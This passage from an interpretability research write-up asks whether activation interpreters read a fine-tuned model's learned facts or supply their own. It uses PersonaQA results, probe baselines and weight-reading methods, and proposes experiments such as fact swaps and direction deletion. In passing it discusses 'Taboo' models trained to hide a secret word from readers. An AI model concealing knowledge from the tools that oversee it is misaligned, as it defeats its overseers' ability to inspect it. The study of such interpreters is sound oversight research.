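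It usually did so if, before fine-tuning, a linear probe could easily read the continent from the last token of the place name. Across 70 relations, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and success on new places was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how common the subjects were. They call facts that support such generalization "active" and facts that a model can only recall "inert".

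The fine-tuned model may not represent "crab" at "Munich". It only has to learn that Europe goes with "crab", and it could do that in its later layers. An interpreter trained on the original model would then find "Europe" at the name but not "crab". The experiment did not test this, but it shows that a new fact can depend on a direction at the name without having its own direction there.

Maria Silva's food lacks even that support, because the researchers shuffled the attributes so that nothing about her predicts pizza. The copy has to store her case individually. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning on new individuals mostly changes feed-forward layers and leaves attention patterns relatively stable. Part of the evidence is that a toy network with one hidden layer reproduced the models' behavior. However, the finding doesn't show whether a changed feed-forward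 layer adds "pizza" at "Silva" or produces it from an identifier at a later token.

### PersonaQA in three versions

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues created PersonaQA, the test from which Maria Silva comes, to find out whose knowledge an interpreter reports. Their dataset has 72 invented people and three versions:

| Version | Name | Country | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket | Scrabble |
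| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing | Ticket to Ride |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball | Lexical Read |

In the original version, the facts fit the name, so a reader can often guess them. Shuffling removes that link, although a reader who guesses a common answer may still be right by luck. In the fantasy version, the names and answers are invented words, so nobody could guess the answers.

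The researchers fine-tuned a base Llama-3.1-8B on each version and recorded its activations on the prompt "My name is", followed by a name. They gave these to an interpreter trained with Latent Interpretation Tuning, the method of Pan and colleagues. As a baseline, an ordinary model got the prompt as text. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Target and reader | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
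|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text only | 36 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| Original, interpreter | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffled, interpreter | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Shuffled, interpreter, scored against the original facts | 94 | 17 | 3 | 49 | 36 | 42 |

The interpreter was evidently recovering the name and using its own associations with it, rather than reading the target's knowledge, as the second row alone might suggest. In the last row, the target had learned the shuffled facts, such as that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, but the interpreter gave the country that the name suggests 94 percent of the time. It gave these original countries even more often than when it read the target that had learned them.

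Patchscopes' higher scores on the shuffled version, 24 percent on sports and 27 percent on board games, may partly reflect repeated attempts at each question. Li and colleagues patched each activation into every layer of the reading model in turn, and counted a question as correct if any of the resulting answers was right. An ordinary model given the same number of attempts without activations scored 19 percent on both.

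On the fantasy version, every method scored zero. The target had learned the facts, since it completed sentences about these people correctly 50 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. But the zero scores are weak evidence about where the target stores those facts. The original model had no direction for "Zephyrball", so fine-tuning may have written a new one at the person's name, which the interpreter would never have encountered. Both the shared-primitives explanation and surface similarity predict failure in that case. The shuffled version is a better test of transfer because it combines familiar words in new ways.

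### When the interpreter and the target know different things

Li and colleagues next changed which facts the interpreter was trained on. They made a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained a target model on all of them. They trained the interpreter first on the biographies of 160 of these people, then on activations as usual. They tested it on the other 40, so its training had covered the kinds of answers but not the facts about these people. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the target's activations for the same 160 people.

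In a further test, the interpreter read activations from the original Llama, which had not learned about any of them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Attribute | Probe | Interpreter, target knows the people | Interpreter, target does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Food | 38 | 25 | 45 |
| Drink | 30 | 33 | 28 |
| Music | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Sport | 25 | 15 | 26 |
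| Game | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Average | 25 | 24 | 27 |

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful interpreter should score zero in the last column, since the activations can't contain facts that the target never learned. The interpreter did about as well as when the target had learned the facts. They conclude that interpreters draw on their own knowledge and may need training on the same kind of data as their targets.

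The last column shows that the interpreter adds facts of its own, but the comparison between the columns is less clear because similar averages may have different causes. Li and colleagues describe the names in the last test as ones the interpreter had learned, so it could have recovered a name and supplied that person's facts itself. For the 40 new people, it could at best read the answer from the target or choose among ten familiar answers, and random choice would be right about 10 percent of the time. Testing the interpreter on the same 40 names with both targets would have shown how much the target's knowledge contributed.

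Training two models on the same data also does not guarantee that they represent it along the same directions. The interpreter and the target both learned the word "Zephyrball", but in separate rounds of fine-tuning, so they may represent it differently. The gain from zero to 24 percent could come from the interpreter knowing more possible answers rather than reading the target's activations better.

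### How much the probe's 25 percent proves

The probe had direct access to the last token's activation but averaged only 25 percent. This suggests, but may not prove, that little information about the attributes is present at the name. Karvonen and colleagues cite the 25 percent figure to put their own oracles' low scores in context.

But the probe had to learn ten categories in a space of 4,096 dimensions from only 160 people, or about 16 examples per category. The researchers also stopped its training after five iterations and tested only layer 15. With 40 test people, each score has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

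The target had also barely learned the people's countries. It completed sentences about them correctly only 20 percent of the time, compared with 78 to 97 percent for the other five attributes. Neither a probe nor an interpreter could be expected to do much better on countries, but leaving countries out raises the probe's average only to 27 percent.

An interpreter might therefore be able to read more than the probe did. The probe's score is still moderate evidence against a strong version of the first possibility, in which each attribute is as prominent at the name as a Taboo word is in a Taboo copy, because sixteen examples might well be enough to find a direction that prominent. The result is consistent with fainter directions, or with attributes that become readable at another layer.

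### The replication with Activation Oracles

The original dataset was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own and used only a shuffled version. They trained each copy to respond to "Name: Maria Silva" with one of her biographies or interviews. On the open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was about 5 percent without interpreter training and 14 percent with the full training mix. On Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, it reached 35 percent.

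The higher score for Haiku is hard to interpret. All the training mixes gave about the same accuracy, so the additional kinds of training data don't explain it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the Claude copy may have internalized the facts differently, or that the higher score may come from differences in how they trained the oracle. They changed all of the Claude oracle's weights instead of adding a LoRA correction, used activations from a single middle layer, and replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it.

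The main question about the 14 percent is how much guessing contributes. Even after shuffling, some answers are more common than others. If a share p(v) of the people have the answer v, and the oracle gives that answer at a rate q(v) regardless of the person, its expected accuracy is

p(v₁)·q(v₁) + p(v₂)·q(v₂) + …

If 20 percent of the people like football and the oracle answers "football" half the time, guessing alone gets it 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent accuracy on the question about sports. Karvonen and colleagues note that an attribute value often occurs only three to five times among the 100 people, which limits how often guesses of those values can be right. But the untrained model's accuracy is a poor estimate of the guessing rate, because training may make an interpreter more likely to name any plausible food.

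The yes-or-no version provides better evidence. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a constant answer scores 50 percent. On all four models, the trained oracles clearly outperformed Patchscopes and the oracles trained only on system-prompt questions. On Llama and Qwen, they also outperformed the fine-tuned copies. Guessing from the name can't explain these results, unless the false options happened to be less common than the true ones. If the results hold up, some of the copy's knowledge is present in its activations when the prompt contains only the name.

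The position of that knowledge in the prompt is less certain. The oracles did better with activations from the whole prompt than with only the activation from the last token of the name. "My name is" comes before her name, so it can't have contributed facts about her. The additional accuracy must come from "Maria", from any chat markers after the name, or from the oracle reading several activations better than one. If it comes from the markers, the copy may gather her attributes there rather than at "Silva", in preparation for a reply.

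### Knowledge that depends on the question

The copies themselves correctly answered more than 80 percent of open questions like "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions like "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the facts may not be robustly represented in the activations, which would help explain the oracles' low scores.

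One possible explanation for this pattern is that the activations at the name hold only an identifier, and the later layers learned to fetch the sport only when the copy was about to output it. Another is that the activations at the name already contain the sport, but the copy fails to compare it with "hockey". The oracles' success on the same questions favors the second explanation, at least for Llama and Qwen.

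Other research also suggests that a model can have a fact but be unable to use it in a new format. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models learn to recall a fact and to recognize it at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a very simple model, fine-tuning can make stored facts available under a new prompt format without revisiting each one, but only if it covers enough of the relations and sentence patterns through which the model first learned them. Otherwise, some facts can remain inaccessible in that format. The biographies and interviews about Maria Silva describe what she likes but contain few, if any, yes-or-no questions about it.

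A better-known failure is the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". A copy that can name Maria Silva's favorite food might be unable to say who loves both pizza and mancala. We would expect this if fine-tuning stores a one-way path from the name to the attributes. Such a path could add "pizza" at the name or retrieve it later, so the reversal curse does not distinguish between the first two possibilities.

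*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a cause that would matter more for interpreters. It conjectures that models represent a concept differently when they read it as a subject than when they predict it as an object, and that they entangle different concepts. If so, "pizza" may have a different direction when a copy is about to say it than when the copy has just read it. An interpreter would have to recognize the direction for the word about to be said in order to read the favorite food. Training it to predict the words that come next might teach it that direction, which could be part of why context prediction helps.

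### Facts that the model cannot build on

Two-step questions test whether a model can use one fact to look up another. To name the capital of Maria Silva's country, the model has to find her country and then its capital. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) trained transformers on such questions and left different parts out of the training data. The models could answer new questions if each fact had appeared in the same step, first or second, of other two-step questions. If a fact had never appeared in that step, models that had to answer directly failed, even if they knew the fact from one-step questions. Models that could write out their reasoning gave inconsistent results.

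Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found the same kind of failure in models trained to predict every token, as language models are. A standard transformer answered almost none of the two-step questions whose intermediate answer had not appeared in any two-step training example. They then designed three variants that run through their layers twice and pass the intermediate answer to the second run as an ordinary input token. Two of the three answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer.

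This suggests that the form of the intermediate answer is part of the problem. A model may work out the country at a layer, or in a representation, from which it cannot start a second lookup. But the form is not the whole problem, because when Zhang and Chen trained the new models to predict every token, the models' accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts.

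The first fact may still be present in the activation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the model often retrieved the intermediate answer correctly, but its higher layers then failed to use it. An interpreter might therefore be able to read Maria Silva's country from an activation even though the copy cannot name the capital. Conversely, if the copy retrieves the country only in its last layers, it can answer the simple question even though an interpreter reading the middle layers does not find it.

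### Reading the weights instead

If the fact is in the new weights but not in the activation, one alternative is to read the weights directly. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, do this for documents. They use an existing network, Doc-to-LoRA, which converts a document into a LoRA correction in a single pass. The method has three steps:

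1. The base model reads the document, and the network compresses the resulting activations into a block of numbers. For Qwen3-4B, the block has 36 layers × 8 ranks × 512 entries, or 147,456 numbers.
2. A linear map turns this block into corrections to the base model's feed-forward layers.
3. The researchers add the corrections to the base model and ask it questions, without giving it the document.

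In one example with Mistral-7B, the document was a recipe for the pasta dish cacio e pepe. When asked which cheese the recipe uses, the corrected model answered "Pecorino Romano". So changes to feed-forward layers are enough to supply a specific fact that isn't in the prompt.

Unlike an Activation Oracle, the reader here has the new weights, so it can answer the question whether the corrections add the cheese to an early activation or retrieve it only when the question is asked. The equivalent test for Maria Silva is to ask the fine-tuned copy itself, which answers correctly more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the oracle. That gap includes information that the copy can retrieve with its weights but does not make readable in the activations at her name, as well as information that the oracle fails to read.

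Mansuri and colleagues also read points that do not correspond to any document. They averaged the blocks for physics papers in the same field and asked the resulting model to name the field. A panel of language models accepted 73.3 percent of these labels, but none of the labels for random clusters of papers. When they mixed the blocks for the pasta recipe and a Japanese udon recipe equally, the model described udon in a creamy Parmesan sauce.

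Such mixtures are less simple than sums of activations. A LoRA correction is a product of two matrices, BA, and averaging the blocks averages each matrix separately. For two documents, the result is

(½B₁ + ½B₂)(½A₁ + ½A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Each document's own correction has only a quarter of its original strength, and the two middle terms belong to neither document. So a sensible description of the mixture does not show that the model kept both sets of facts and combined them by a rule.

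Here too, the interpreter's own knowledge can distort its descriptions. When two recipes were mixed, its description included heavy cream, which was in neither, and Parmesan instead of Pecorino. When the researchers reduced the magnitude of a document's vectors, the model's descriptions became more general and eventually reverted to what the base model would produce without the vectors.

Doc-to-LoRA always produces the same correction for the same document, but ordinary LoRA training starts from random values and can produce different corrections for the same text. A separate interpreter that took the matrices as input would therefore have to recognize the same fact in many different forms. Loading the correction into the model avoids this problem, because the model only has to run with it. However, loading reveals a fact only if the model answers honestly. It would reveal Maria Silva's favorite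 food, but loading a Taboo copy's correction just recreates the Taboo copy, which still does not reveal its secret word.

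## Experiments that would separate the three explanations

Accuracy alone rarely shows how an interpreter reached its answers, because interpreters that work in very different ways can give the same answers on ordinary activations. Researchers therefore need inputs on which the three explanations predict different answers.

### Three readers in a small vector space

In this illustration, an activation has five entries. One is for the background, meaning everything about the text that has nothing to do with food. The others are for pizza, sushi, liver and a food that the original model doesn't know. A food that the person likes adds +1 to its entry, and a food that the person hates adds −1. The readers learn from two activations:

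likes pizza, hates liver = (0, 1, 0, −1, 0)
likes sushi, hates liver = (4, 0, 1, −1, 0)

Each reader then has to name the food that a person likes:

- **Lookup** finds the closer of the two training activations and repeats its answer.
- **The direction reader** ignores the background and checks how large each food's entry is, whatever its sign. Liver was never the right answer in training, so it names pizza or sushi, whichever has the larger entry.
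- **The role reader** has learned that plus means liked and minus means hated, for any food it knows. It names the food with the largest positive entry.

Lookup represents the part of the surface-similarity explanation that concerns nearby vectors. The direction reader has only shared primitives, and the role reader has both shared primitives and a compositional rule.

| Input | Activation | Right answer | Lookup | Direction reader | Role reader |
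|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight shift | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, −1, 0) | pizza | pizza | pizza | pizza |
| Distant background | (10, 1, 0, −1, 0) | pizza | sushi | pizza | pizza |
| Reversed roles | (0, −1, 0, 1, 0) | liver | pizza | pizza | liver |
| New direction | (0, 0, 0, −1, 1) | the new food | pizza | no answer | no answer |

On the distant background, lookup fails because the activation is 10 away from the pizza example but only √(6² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 6.2 away from the sushi example. On the new direction, the pizza example is closest, at a distance of 1.4. The other two readers have no name to output, though a real language model would probably output a popular food.

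On a test made up only of slight shifts, all three readers score 100 percent. If the test instead has 94 slight shifts and two inputs of each of the other kinds, the values in the table give scores of 94, 96 and 98 percent. If a researcher tests one interpreter and it scores 96 percent, the standard error is about two points, so the score is consistent with any of the three readers.

### Swapping facts between two copies

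Fine-tuning on Maria Silva's biography may shift the activation at her name only slightly. A correct answer could then come from that shift, or from her name and a lucky guess. To find out which, researchers could train two copies that have learned opposite facts:

1. Pair up the invented people at random, for example Maria Silva with Ahmed Hassan, so that the two people in a pair like different foods.
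2. Train copy A on texts in which she likes pizza and he likes sushi, and copy B on the same texts with the two foods exchanged.
3. Check that each copy answers questions according to its own texts.
4. Give both copies the prompt "My name is Maria Silva" and pass the activations to the same interpreter with the same question.
5. Count how often the interpreter names the food that the copy learned, and how often it names the food that the other copy learned.

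Guessing can't produce a difference between these two counts. Suppose the interpreter recovers only the name, and answers "pizza" 60 percent of the time and "sushi" 10 percent of the time for either copy:

| Copy | Names this copy's food | Names the other copy's food |
|---|---|---|
| A, which learned pizza | 60% | 10% |
| B, which learned sushi | 10% | 60% |
| Average | 35% | 35% |

The popularity of pizza cancels out, so any excess in the middle column must come from what the copies learned. This is also a better baseline than an untrained interpreter's score.

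The copies also differ because of randomness in their training. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a control that can be adapted to this problem. It moved activations between questions that a model had answered with high or low confidence, in all four combinations. Swaps between questions with the same confidence showed how much disruption any foreign activation causes. The same 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence questions each received both high- and low-confidence activations, and the exchanged questions and answers were matched for length. A similar control here could use a twin of copy A, trained on the same facts with a different random seed. If the interpreter's answers change as much between the twins as between A and B, the changes don't reflect the facts.

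If the answers follow the swap, neither text inversion nor the interpreter's own knowledge can explain them, because the text and the interpreter are the same for A and B. That would leave shared primitives, with or without rules. If the answers don't follow the swap, the fact may be absent from the activation at "Silva". Reading the activation just before the copy names the food would test this. If the interpreter succeeds there but fails at "Silva", that would suggest the copy retrieves the food only when it is about to name it.

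No one seems to have published the complete swap, but several experiments come close. In a single-word version, Taboo copies received identical prompts, and the interpreter's answers followed the weights. PersonaQA paired the same names with original and shuffled facts, and the interpreter's answers stayed with the original facts. Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the target and the interpreter answer differently when given the same text. If the target's activations then change the interpreter's answer, the interpreter may be reading the target's knowledge.

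*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a similar crossed design to study belief. It trained a separate model on each of several false facts, then used a lens, a readout fitted on the original model, to measure how strongly each model treats a statement as false. The average score was 0.006 for the fact a model was trained on and 0.324 for the facts the other models were trained on. So the readout depended on what each model had been taught, though the lens measures only truth and falsity and can't identify a food.

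The paper notes that a low score is ambiguous. The model may have stopped regarding the statement as false, or it may still do so but encode falsity in a way that a lens fitted on the original model misses. To check, the researchers compared the readout with how often a model still held to a fact after two rebuttals. A model trained with reinforcement learning held less often to facts with a higher falsity readout. The third step of the swap similarly checks whether each copy's behavior matches the facts it was supposed to learn.

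### How many readings the swap needs

The PersonaQA results of Karvonen and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the interpreter names the copy's own fact in p = 14 percent of readings and the other copy's fact in q = 5 percent. Score these answers +1 and −1, and all others 0. The average score is p − q = 0.09, and its variance per reading is

p + q − (p − q)² = 0.19 − 0.0081 ≈ 0.182

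To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.182 / 0.09² ≈ 176 independent readings

With 100 people, six attributes and two copies, the experiment would produce 1,200 readings and a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 ± 2.4 percentage points.

However, the readings are not independent, because each person contributes 12 and a name that is hard to read may spoil all of them. If the scores for one person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, and the interval widens to 9 ± 4.3 points, which is still narrow enough to detect the effect.

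Differences between copies are a more serious problem. Blasi Núñez and colleagues averaged some of their results over seven Taboo copies and two training runs of the interpreter, so a single copy switching from failure to success in one run raised the average by about seven points. Suppose the effect in the swap test has a standard deviation of five points between pairs of copies. Three pairs would give a 95% confidence interval of 9 ± 12.4 points, which includes zero, while five pairs would give 9 ± 6.2. Adding more people to a single pair would only measure that pair more precisely.

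### Equal shifts with and without meaning

The row with the distant background suggests a test of whether the size of a shift matters or its direction. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' activation shift scales both vectors to the same length, so it depends only on the angle θ between them:

shift = 2(1 − cos θ) / σ²

If σ² were 0.5, for example, a shift of 0.3 would correspond to an angle of about 22 degrees. Researchers could take the original model's activation at "Silva" and turn it by the same angle in four ways:

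- toward the activation of the copy that learned she likes pizza
- along the original model's "pizza" direction, estimated from ordinary texts about pizza
- along the difference between two ordinary texts unrelated to food
- along a random direction

If only closeness matters, all four changes should affect the interpreter's answers about equally. If the interpreter reads shared directions, adding the "pizza" direction should make it answer "pizza", while the random direction and the difference between two ordinary texts should not. The copy's own shift should also produce "pizza" if it contains that direction. The random direction is a weak control by itself, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it hardly overlaps with any concept. The difference between the activations for two ordinary texts is a fairer control, because the model produces such changes naturally.

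Researchers could then keep the "pizza" component fixed and increase the background. A lookup should fail once the nearest training activation has a different answer. A direction reader should tolerate a larger background, but it can also fail if it discards the vector's length. In the toy example, scaling the vectors to length 1 leaves a pizza entry of 0.71 on the training background but only 0.10 on the distant one. A linear probe given the same scaled vectors would show whether the food can still be read from them.

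Blasi Núñez and colleagues' reconstruction results already suggest that the size of a shift doesn't fully determine how much accuracy an NLA loses, because similar shifts reduced accuracy much more for some NLAs than for others. But those comparisons were between different models and covered only reconstruction.

### Removing a concept from the interpreter's training

An interpreter that relies on stored examples should do badly on a concept that its training never included. Researchers could train one interpreter without any examples about the moon and another without any about ships, then test both on Taboo copies hiding "moon" and "ship". Using both words controls for one being easier than the other. The effect of removing a word is

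½ · [(accuracy of "no ship" − accuracy of "no moon") on "moon" copies + (accuracy of "no moon" − accuracy of "no ship") on "ship" copies]

The researchers should remove texts about the moon from the training data as well as removing "moon" from the answers, and do the same for close relatives such as "lunar". An interpreter trained on texts about the moon, but never asked to mention it, might develop the kind of blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found. A third interpreter, trained with those texts but never with "moon" as an answer, would show how large the blind spot is.

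However, filtering the oracle's million training examples doesn't remove what it learned about the moon in pre-training. The weights it shares with its target come from pre-training on vast amounts of text, including many mentions of the moon. If accuracy stays the same after filtering, the oracle doesn't need examples of the concept in its own training, but it may still depend on pre-training.

Starting the interpreter from a different model doesn't solve the problem, because that model was also trained on text about the moon, and its directions differ from the target's. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that interpreters usually do worse on another model's activations, with a larger drop for precise facts than for classification or the gist of a text. A low score could therefore come from the mismatch between the models rather than from the missing concept.

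A stricter design would pre-train one model on text without the concept and then make two copies of it. Only the target copy would be trained on the concept, while the other would be trained as the interpreter. Both would start with the same directions. This design would test a concept that the target has newly acquired, rather than an old one missing from the interpreter's training.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a weaker version of this test. They trained an NLA further on some Taboo words, and it became better at naming others left out of that further training. Those other words had not been removed from its earlier training, so the result shows that skill at reading some words can transfer to others, but not that the NLA can read a concept it has never encountered.

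### The same foods in opposite roles

To test for compositional rules, researchers could train copy A on texts in which Maria Silva loves pizza and hates sushi, and copy B on texts in which she loves sushi and hates pizza. Both copies connect the same two foods with her, so an interpreter must do more than detect the foods to tell which one she loves. The texts should mention the loved and hated foods equally often and in random order, so that neither frequency nor position reveals which food she loves.

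Text inversion doesn't help the interpreter if the facts are only in the copies' weights. Putting the reversed roles in the prompt would be simpler, but the interpreter could then recover the sentence from the activations and work out the roles from the word order, as any language model can.

The interpreter answers three questions about each copy: which foods are connected with this person, which one she loves, and which one she hates. An interpreter with primitives but no rules should name both foods for the first question and do no better than guessing on the other two. An interpreter with both primitives and rules should answer all three correctly.

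The question about hate detects a shortcut. The copy may represent a loved food more strongly than a hated one, and an interpreter that always names the most strongly represented food would then answer every question about love correctly. It would name the same food when asked what she hates, so researchers should count a case as correct only if both answers are correct. An interpreter that always names two different foods can still pass half the time by chance, so scores near 50 percent would not be evidence about rules.

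Some cases should go against expectations, like the person in the toy example who likes liver and hates pizza, so that general knowledge about popular foods would lead to the wrong answer.

If the interpreter names both foods but confuses which is loved and which is hated, that would be good evidence that it lacks a rule it can apply here, provided that the activation contains this information. Testing a probe that distinguishes loved from hated foods on foods outside its training data could check whether the activation contains it. The copy's correct answers wouldn't show this, because the copy may work out which food is which in later layers.

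### A concept the original model lacks

None of the toy readers can name the new food, so this experiment is mainly useful for comparing their errors. A lookup should give the answer for the closest familiar activation, while an interpreter that reads directions may indicate that something is missing or give a generic answer.

The fantasy version of PersonaQA is a partial test, and every method scored zero on it. But asking for an invented name is a harsh way to test whether an interpreter can read an invented concept. A biography in Li and colleagues' larger fantasy dataset describes Prismcourt, a sport played with holographic equipment on courts that change their layout at random. An interpreter might recognize a sport with changing courts without being able to produce the word "Prismcourt". Questions about such properties would show whether the copy built the new concept from familiar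 ones.

A correct description would therefore support shared primitives, because it would mean that much of the "new" concept was made of old ones. Researchers could also teach the copy an arbitrary category that is harder to build from old concepts, such as a made-up label for 200 unrelated common words. They would need to confirm with a probe that the copy's activations mark these words, and check whether the direction that marks them is new or reused. If an interpreter trained only on the original model could read a new direction, none of the three explanations would account for it.

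The same setup can test whether the interpreter learned directions or rules. The researchers could give the interpreter a few examples of people who like the new food, then test it on people who hate that food. A direction reader would identify the food but not the new role. A role reader should get both right immediately, because its rule applies to any food it can identify.

### Deleting what the interpreter reads

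The remaining experiment tests whether the interpreter and the copy depend on the same direction. Let u be the original model's "pizza" direction, scaled to length 1 and estimated from ordinary texts that don't mention Maria Silva. Researchers could remove it from the copy's activation h at her name:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

They would then give h′ to the interpreter, let the copy continue from h′, and ask both about her favorite food. If both answered "pizza" before the change, there are four possible outcomes:

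| | Copy still answers "pizza" | Copy no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpreter still answers "pizza"** | Neither needs this direction | The copy needs it, but the interpreter has another source or is guessing |
| **Interpreter no longer does** | The interpreter reads a trace, or the copy has another route to the fact | Both depend on a direction from the original model |

The bottom right outcome would be strong evidence for shared primitives, because u comes from the original model but deleting it changes the copy's behavior. The evidence would be weaker if any deletion of this size had the same effect, so the researchers should also remove directions for other foods, matched for size, and check that the copy still gives her country and favorite sport correctly. They should repeat the deletion in later layers too, since those layers might restore the food from her name.

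*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly with one wording of the prompt but not with another. In the Qwen3 models, moving an activation from the successful run into the failed one recovered the right answer in 66.7 to 90.0 percent of cases. Moving in an activation from a question about a different fact recovered it in only 0 to 23.3 percent. This control shows that most of the effect depended on the particular fact, not on the disturbance caused by replacing an activation.

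Parts of the deletion experiment have been done. Minder and colleagues replaced one component of their copies' activations and found that the copies relied on it, but they chose that component by averaging differences between models rather than by testing what an interpreter reads. Bersia and Gaintseva removed parts of the oracle's training, which shows where the oracle fails but not what the target uses.

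An easier test for NLAs changes the description instead of the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) changes only one claim in a description, for example from "likes pizza" to "likes sushi". If the reconstructor recovers the activation equally well from both versions, the reconstruction score provides no support for that claim. The paper uses these edits to judge whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, but explicitly leaves open whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute.

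*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this gap affects reconstruction scores in general, and compares it to people's explanations of their own behavior, which can differ from what caused that behavior. An experiment can test whether a description is right about what the activation does only by changing the activation and observing the copy.
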